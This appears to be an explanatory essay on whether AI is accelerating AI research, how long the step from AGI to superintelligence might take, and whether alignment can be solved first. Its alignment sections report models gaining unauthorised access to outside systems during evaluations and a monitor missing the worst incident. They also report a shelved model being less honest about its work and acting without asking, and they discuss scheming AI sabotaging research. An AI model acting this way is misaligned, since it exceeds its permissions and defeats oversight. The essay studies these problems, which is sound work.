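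The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude needs slightly less direction on many similar tasks, they can all cross from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. The index doesn't measure speed either, because a person who checks Claude's work carefully may save little time. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would help with the first problem more than the second.

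### Running experiments and choosing them

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

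Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a work session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to take a detour, showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the answers from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% by April.

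The 64% doesn't mean that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because it covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Evidence from longer projects is encouraging but limited. When Anthropic gave agents an open problem in alignment research, they designed every experiment themselves and did far better than two human researchers. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In response to doubts about AI systems' judgement, Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and that brilliant new ideas arrive years apart. This is a reasonable argument for expecting faster progress with people still in charge, but a weaker one for expecting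 AI to build its successors alone, because the AI would then have to choose well among thousands of possible increments.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first target. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

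The definition sets no threshold, so the claim depends on several indirect measurements. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was consuming more than $600 of AI services a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

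Each researcher also ran more experiments, with a record in August 2026. Some of this increase would probably have happened without agents, because OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot since 2025. Researchers also now ask one another for less help, which is better evidence of the agents' effect. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

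OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the ones in the definition of an intern, which take a few days. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The system seems to fit the name "intern" because it can do substantial work but needs someone to check on it.

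### METR's estimate of the overall pace

None of these measures shows how much AI speeds up the improvement of the models themselves. Anthropic's estimates of that speed-up rose during 2026. In April, it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of improvement. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

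METR estimated that scores on a set of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is higher than Haiku's figure partly because METR could include new models that Anthropic had not released. After considering other evidence, METR put the current pace on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

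METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times.

METR itself says that causes other than automated research probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. A good new training method can speed up progress even if people invent it without AI's help. This seems to have happened before. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had sped up compared with the trend since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

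The benchmarks could also be misleading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. He would therefore watch Anthropic's index most closely, since those skills matter most for starting a feedback loop. However, METR warns that its own estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because the tasks are easy to verify. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

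Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

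METR's report is at least a check on Anthropic's own claims. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, and it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What would show that the loop sustains itself

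Even a real doubling caused entirely by AI would not prove that AI research had become self-reinforcing. If better tools doubled researchers' output once and then stopped improving, progress would stay twice as fast but would not accelerate further. METR compared one period with another, so its result is consistent with both a one-time speedup and the start of a lasting acceleration.

To tell them apart, researchers would need to see the pace rise again with each new generation of models, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. This is hard to observe because computing power keeps growing. Kwa puts that growth at about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's rule, that alone would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year.

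They would also need evidence that AI was the cause. A company could give a new model to some research teams a month before the others and compare how many improvements each group contributed to the next training run. Ordinary trials are becoming difficult. METR couldn't run a randomised trial because developers were so unwilling to work without AI.

Other signs that the loop no longer depended on people would be Anthropic starting to record work at AL5 and OpenAI's researchers stepping in less often on tasks lasting days. AI systems would also have to choose research directions that turned out well, instead of mainly carrying out ones people chose. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

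## How long would it take to get from AGI to superintelligence?

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive combines the date of AGI with the interval between AGI and superintelligence. The two can vary independently. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may think superintelligence will follow within a month because so many chips will be available by then, while someone who believes AGI is already here may think superintelligence is 30 years away. Altman's plan depends more on the interval, which is the time developers would have for studying human-level systems before they had to deal with far more capable ones.

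### A decade of research in a year

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known case that superintelligence would soon follow AGI. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.2 each year, close to DeepMind's figure of three. Over ten years, that rate would multiply effective compute by about 100,000. He argues that automated researchers could achieve the same gain in a year or less.

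Aschenbrenner's calculation starts from the chips he expected companies to own in 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and soon afterwards run them at many times human speed. When he wrote, a leading company had a few hundred researchers. Research effort would therefore grow roughly a millionfold, while his argument requires only that progress become ten times as fast.

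Aschenbrenner leaves that large margin mainly because the new researchers would have no extra computing power for experiments. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little at the frontier, presumably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them worked on the wrong problems and didn't know what the companies had learned internally. That explains part of the difference but doesn't show what a well-informed researcher could do without more chips. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Tenfold is the top of that range, although he expects better intuition and smaller experiments to help too.

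He also gives a slower scenario, in which the last few parts of the job are hard to automate. In that scenario, research runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27, more than three times as fast in 2027–28 and more than ten times as fast in 2028–29, and superintelligence still arrives by the end of the decade.

The weakest step is the one from effective compute to intelligence. Aschenbrenner notes that a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, likens those models to a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of that size on top of AGI. But GPT-4 resembled a high-school student much more in exams than on long projects. If the next jump in intelligence were smaller than his comparison suggests, the research could go as he predicts and still fall short of superintelligence as DeepMind defines it. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that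 the essay's claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, because he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

### How AI 2027 turns 118 years into one

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The calculation behind it is more explicit than Aschenbrenner's. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each step between milestones, they estimated how many years human researchers would need with no help from AI and a fixed supply of chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

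| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer but much faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, on the same terms | 25 times | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 times | 95 |
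| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best person | 2,000 times | – |

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human work. To turn them into calendar time, suppose that the speed-up rises smoothly across each gap, from $m_1$ at the start to $m_2$ at the end, by the same percentage for each equal portion of the work. A gap that would take people $H$ years then takes

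$$T = \frac{H}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}\left(\frac{1}{m_1}-\frac{1}{m_2}\right)$$

The first gap takes nearly five months, the second about three and a half, and the third just under two, for a total of a little over ten months. The third gap takes the least time even though it contains most of the work, because the speed-up grows faster than the work does. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that drew from a range of values for each gap, and their median was 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028.

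The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. The researchers assumed that the field would need about ten years of accumulated research to automate its median researcher and five more to match its best, which increases the total by half. They defined the next milestone as twice as large a step, so the total has to increase by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years.

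The estimates of the speed-ups rest on even weaker evidence. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied together every advantage they could think of and got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They then built an estimate from small surveys. Researchers working 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers, adjusted the result downwards, and guessed that this would cut progress to 22% of what the extra speed would otherwise allow, leaving a speed-up of about seven. They multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, basing the 2.5 on answers from eight friends in the industry. Then they roughly halved the result because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. A different survey, of five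 people, led to 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 offers only limited reassurance, since both estimates use answers from the same eight friends. The interval is also very sensitive to these numbers, since halving every speed-up would double the time each gap takes. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers said research could accelerate by two to 20 times. At a constant 20 times the human pace, 118 years of research would take about six years, and at twice the human pace it would take 59.

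Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 to one million human years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. "About a year" is the middle of a very wide distribution, and it is counted from the arrival of a superhuman coder, not from AGI. AGI needs only median ability, so it could arrive well before a superhuman coder, which would make the interval from AGI to superintelligence longer.

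In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the main objection to a fast takeoff. Sceptics expect the takeoff to last decades because one set of bottlenecks will slow AI research and another, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories, will slow automation of the economy. Alexander disputes the first set, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently and that algorithms have supplied about half of AI scaling since 2020. However, researchers made such gains with a growing supply of chips, whereas the forecast assumes a fixed one. Eth and Davidson noted the same problem with their own estimates.

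### Surveys of the interval

Few surveys ask directly about the time from AGI to superintelligence. The largest is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. The survey asked a random subset to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 282 people who answered gave a median probability of 10% that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and 60% that there would be within thirty years.

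The respondents' estimate of a 10% chance within two years implies a much slower transition than Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027* predicts, and the question's wording widens the gap. The two years begin when machines are already far above the median person, so some of the progress from AGI to superintelligence has already happened. A machine also counts as "vastly better" if it is only vastly cheaper, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Given how fast AI prices have fallen, 10% looks low, and some respondents may have overlooked the clause about cost.

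AI Impacts asked another 299 people about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it was unlikely to be. These answers predate the automation of coding in 2025 and 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has asked about the interval since December 2021. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) asks how many months will separate a weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. The community's answer has shortened since late 2024, though not steadily:

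| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | – | 332 |
| 2026 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months | 357 |

The definitions are again unusual. Weak AGI means a single system that passes a few tests a typical college-educated person could pass, such as a Turing test and a school mathematics exam. Superintelligence means matching or beating the best people at any task humans could do in 2021, including physical ones such as professional football. A machine could qualify without meeting DeepMind's standard of outperforming a large group of experts, but it would need excellent robots. When casens, who wrote the question, had a median of 32.6 months, the forecast for a related question about a superintelligent "oracle" was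 22.4 months.

The question on casens's page is not scheduled to resolve until 2200, so forecasters have little to gain from getting it right. In 2026 the Metaculus median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the platform's median date for the first "general AI system", which is an easier target. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't have to be consistent, but this order suggests that many people answered each question without looking at the others.

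### Time horizons and the date of automated coding

Forecasters who want something firmer than opinion often extrapolate METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

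where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply success declines. The 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and a model with a horizon of five hours may finish such a task in minutes. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For a preview of Anthropic's Mythos it was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), against at least 16 hours at 50%.

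The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months. A forecaster extrapolating from 16 hours to a month of full-time work, which is about 3.4 doublings, would get ten months at the fastest of these rates and two years at the slowest.

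METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating $h$ requires failures as well as successes, and the best models fail too few of the tasks. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. The existing figures also depend on modelling choices, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The scale can't extend to superintelligence, because it is based on how long tasks take people, and a superintelligence could do tasks that people can't.

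*AI 2027* used these horizons to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, and its date depended heavily on an assumption that each doubling might be faster than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that this assumption affected the result far more than the data did. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a worker who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But fitting curves that reach infinity by a fixed date has a poor record. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population growth and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November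 2026.

The forecasters have changed their dates several times. Lifland lengthened his timelines in May 2025 after feedback, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, and added an analysis of how much the accelerating curve mattered. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both the timelines and takeoff models. It predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it predicted less help from AI up to that point. The group also compared its scenario with the events of 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028 instead of March 2027.

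The forecasters then moved the date forward again, in a November 2026 update that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They deserve credit for publishing their revisions, but a date that moves by years in both directions within 12 months is a weak basis for a schedule. The grading also tested only the early part of the scenario. Nobody can yet check the speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times that determine the time from AGI to superintelligence.

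### Why the dates are decades apart

Published dates range from this decade to the end of the century, partly because they refer to different events:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | A model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend in time horizons holds |
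| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of "true superintelligence" | About 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | A single system that passes a few tests (weak AGI) | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | A general AI system | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

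Altman expects superintelligence about two decades before the institute's panel expects AGI. Much of that gap comes from the panel's requirement that AGI cover every occupation. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the panel's AGI, while Altman's "early version" of superintelligence can have weaknesses. Metaculus's general AI has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skill and score highly on knowledge and programming benchmarks, as Longterm Wiki explains, but it doesn't have to replace any particular profession. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Including the other 20% would make the dates later.

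Differences in definition don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest AI Impacts survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, gives even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Those tasks include physical work, so this should be harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, yet the forecast date is eight years earlier. The same survey's forecast for when every occupation would be fully automatable was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same world, and the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully account for the 56-year difference. Respondents may think of an impressive machine when they read about tasks, but of surgeons and plumbers when they read about occupations.

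Survey respondents may also choose dates partly out of habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that a small set of past predictions tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern, since their estimate fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which is within that range. One early result suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. By May, the Mythos preview's 80% horizon was already within the range that the median experts and superforecasters predicted for 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

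Researchers also disagree about whether the period between AGI and superintelligence has already begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In the poll, 22% said that AGI already existed, 6% said that superintelligence did, and about half thought that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

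Companies may also know that AGI exists before the public does. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Metaculus dates AGI by its public announcement. If a company used an AGI internally for a year before announcing it, outsiders would have a year less to prepare than the forecast interval between AGI and superintelligence.

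## Can alignment be solved before superintelligence is built?

Estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence run from months to decades, so nobody knows how long developers would have for the alignment work that Altman puts first. He says this work must let developers "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". That goal assumes that people can fully solve alignment and check the solution before they rely on it. It also assumes that methods which work on today's models will work on far stronger ones, and that people collectively want something definite enough to aim at.

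### Is alignment something people can finish?

So far, developers have had to align each new model rather than solving alignment once, and a new model can turn out less aligned than the last. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it scored lower on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to proceed without asking the user, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

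The word "alignment" also covers more than one aim. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, separates goal alignment from value alignment. A model with aligned goals carries out its instructions correctly. A model with aligned values keeps to principles compatible with human interests, even in new, ambiguous or hostile situations. Developers can test goal alignment by setting tasks, but no set of tests can fully establish value alignment, because it concerns situations that nobody has thought of yet.

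Altman has good reason to set the bar high because, as he points out in the same essay, a small misalignment does a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. OpenAI doesn't claim to be near that bar. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that it therefore trains models on isolated computers and monitors what they do. It relies more on alignment later, when a model has wider access to the world. Isolation and monitoring are sensible precautions around a model that people can still outwit, but they would be much less effective around a superintelligence, and preventing harm would depend mostly on alignment.

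Part of the problem may still have a lasting solution. If a training method reliably made any model honest, however capable, developers would not have to reinvent it for each release. Nobody has such a method yet, but the Alignment Research Center, led by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is looking for a theoretical approach of this kind as a backup in case today's methods fail completely.

### Can developers check the answer in advance?

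Ordinary testing can't provide a guarantee, for a simple statistical reason. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each test, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of three in a million. A system that handles a billion requests a day could then fail 3,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble how people will use the system.

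The assumption about resemblance mattered a lot in 2026. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four such incidents across seven runs, or about one run in 70 million, and nothing else as serious. Yet when the company recreated the circumstances of the worst incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare only because the circumstances were rare. Anthropic had never tested that combination of circumstances, and its audits before release gave no warning. The company now says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour is an open research problem.

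Reading a model's written reasoning didn't settle the matter either. In July Anthropic said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, because they kept writing that they were. After a longer investigation it withdrew that claim, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let them carry on with the task. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the same reasoning. This weakens any plan that depends on catching misaligned models by what they write.

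Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This is a lower standard than Altman's, since "acceptably" allows some risk and the argument covers only the stated context, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that the arguments can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings unfamiliar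 behaviour.

### Do results carry over to stronger systems?

Developers can test alignment methods only on the models they have. Pachocki warns that current methods can produce good behaviour under familiar conditions without guaranteeing that it generalises, and that generalisation becomes harder to predict as models grow more capable and autonomous.

Pachocki's own measurements illustrate the problem. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity, his proposed metric, fell on a private OpenAI dataset from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a later model. That model then began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. An improvement of about a sixth therefore came with abilities that the earlier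 models lacked, and testing those models could not show how a successor would use them.

Oversight may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and it wants developers to show that they can monitor a model before they pass the first of its proposed capability thresholds. In the post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman says he expects monitoring and alignment to be the main limits on near-term progress.

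If superintelligence comes from many cooperating copies of an AGI, aligning each copy may not be enough. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from a December 2023 OpenAI experiment on what the company called weak-to-strong generalisation. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model at the level of GPT-2, many of which were wrong. With a training method that encouraged GPT-4 to give more weight to its own confident answers, it performed on language tasks at about the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher. A weak supervisor can therefore draw out abilities that it doesn't have. But the researchers could measure how well the method worked because they knew the correct answers, which people supervising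 a superintelligence often wouldn't know. GPT-4 also had no apparent reason to mislead its teacher.

### What do people collectively want?

Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, thought that Altman's example of misalignment, a social media feed that overrides people's long-term wishes, gave the wrong impression. He worried more that developers would be unable to give a superintelligence any goal they chose. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied that Altman was "wildly optimistic" but that Altman's goal seemed right, because aligning a system to a long-term goal requires being able to align it to some goal. They disagreed about which failure is more likely. A feed does what its designers built it to do, so it is a poor example of an AI system whose goals its designers failed to set.

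In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), who reported their exchange, draws a different lesson from the example. He argues that the feeds are aligned with the companies that run them, and that everyone knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why the companies don't. If he is right, Altman's example of an alignment failure is a failure of incentives, which a better training method wouldn't fix.

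Even a feed that gave each user what they want on reflection might not give people what they want collectively. Suppose three equally large groups rank three designs. Design A shows people what they click on, B shows what they will later be glad to have seen, and C shows what is best for public debate.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
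| 3 | C | A | B |

If three groups rank designs A, B and C, it can happen that two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever design a developer chose, a majority would rather have another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result.

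Another difficulty is that what people "really want over the long-term" is different from what they say they want now. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on alignment, proposed aiming a superintelligence at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody can observe it directly, and different people's extrapolated wishes might never converge.

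Societies make decisions without a single collective will by voting, bargaining and protecting some rights from the majority. Developers have tried similar methods on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The participants agreed on most statements but split into two groups on others. Such a process can produce acceptable rules for a chatbot, but it falls far short of providing a mandate for a superintelligence.

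Mowshowitz's main objection is to the order of Altman's steps. He summarises the plan as solving alignment, spreading superintelligence widely and then muddling through, and he calls it contradictory. He asks how each user can have a lot of freedom if every AI acts on what people collectively want. The plan would be consistent if an AI did whatever its user asked unless the request crossed a boundary set by society. But society would then have to agree on those boundaries before developers could finish solving alignment. Mowshowitz suspects that the real plan is to have that discussion after the singularity.

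He also complains that the essay offers no technical method, "especially if this has to survive wide distribution". Criticizing the lack of a method is a little unfair to a short essay, since OpenAI has described its methods elsewhere, but his point about distribution is stronger. An alignment method that works only while the developer controls the model would satisfy step one but fail during step two, for example once users could retrain the model themselves.

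By December 2026, people were debating what humanity would do with an aligned superintelligence, a debate Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes in *AI #197*. Many participants opposed handing the future over to AI, but Mowshowitz notes that all the known alternatives look even worse in one way or another. He concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for even an aligned one.

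### Having AI do the research

The main proposal for solving alignment in time is to have AI systems do much of the research. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, it could speed up alignment research as well. But people would have to trust AI systems with this research before they knew how to align them.

Christiano worked out an influential answer, iterated amplification, and published experiments on it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. It starts with a model too weak to be dangerous. A person faced with a hard question splits it into easier ones, hands those to copies of the model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new model. In symbols, with $H$ for the human and $M_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds,

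$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)\big)$$

Amplification makes the team more capable than any of its members, and distillation trains one model to do what the team can do. A person takes part in every round and never has to judge an answer far beyond what the team can work out.

The method works only if hard questions can be broken down into easier ones, and some insights may not break down. Each round of training must also teach the model to copy the team's answers without giving it new aims. Small risks add up over many rounds. If each round had a 95% chance of preserving alignment and nobody repaired failures, the chance of getting through ten rounds would be about 60%. The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the human. They showed that the training loop could work, but not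 that people can break down questions of ethics or safety.

OpenAI's Superalignment project, launched in 2023, made automated alignment research a corporate plan, and its best-known result was the weak-to-strong experiment. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. The project's end suggests that a company may not support automated alignment research once that research competes with its products, but it is weak evidence about whether such research can work.

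In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked when people could hand alignment research over to AI. In his account, the AI has to do the research at least as well as the best humans, which doesn't require superintelligence, and people need a good reason to trust the results. They can get one by checking the output, or by understanding how the system produced it and why it would be honest.

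Carlsmith separates empirical research, such as training a model and measuring what changes, from conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a superintelligence was safe. Because empirical work is easier to check, he hopes to automate it first and use the results to learn when AI systems can be trusted with conceptual work. The most serious obstacle he considers is scheming, where an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing aims of its own. A scheming AI could hold back its best ideas or subtly sabotage the research. Automating alignment research also helps only if developers leave enough time between the first AI systems capable of doing it and superintelligence.

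### Anthropic's test of August 2026

The most detailed test of the proposal so far covers its empirical half. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. Kirchner had also worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment.

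| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
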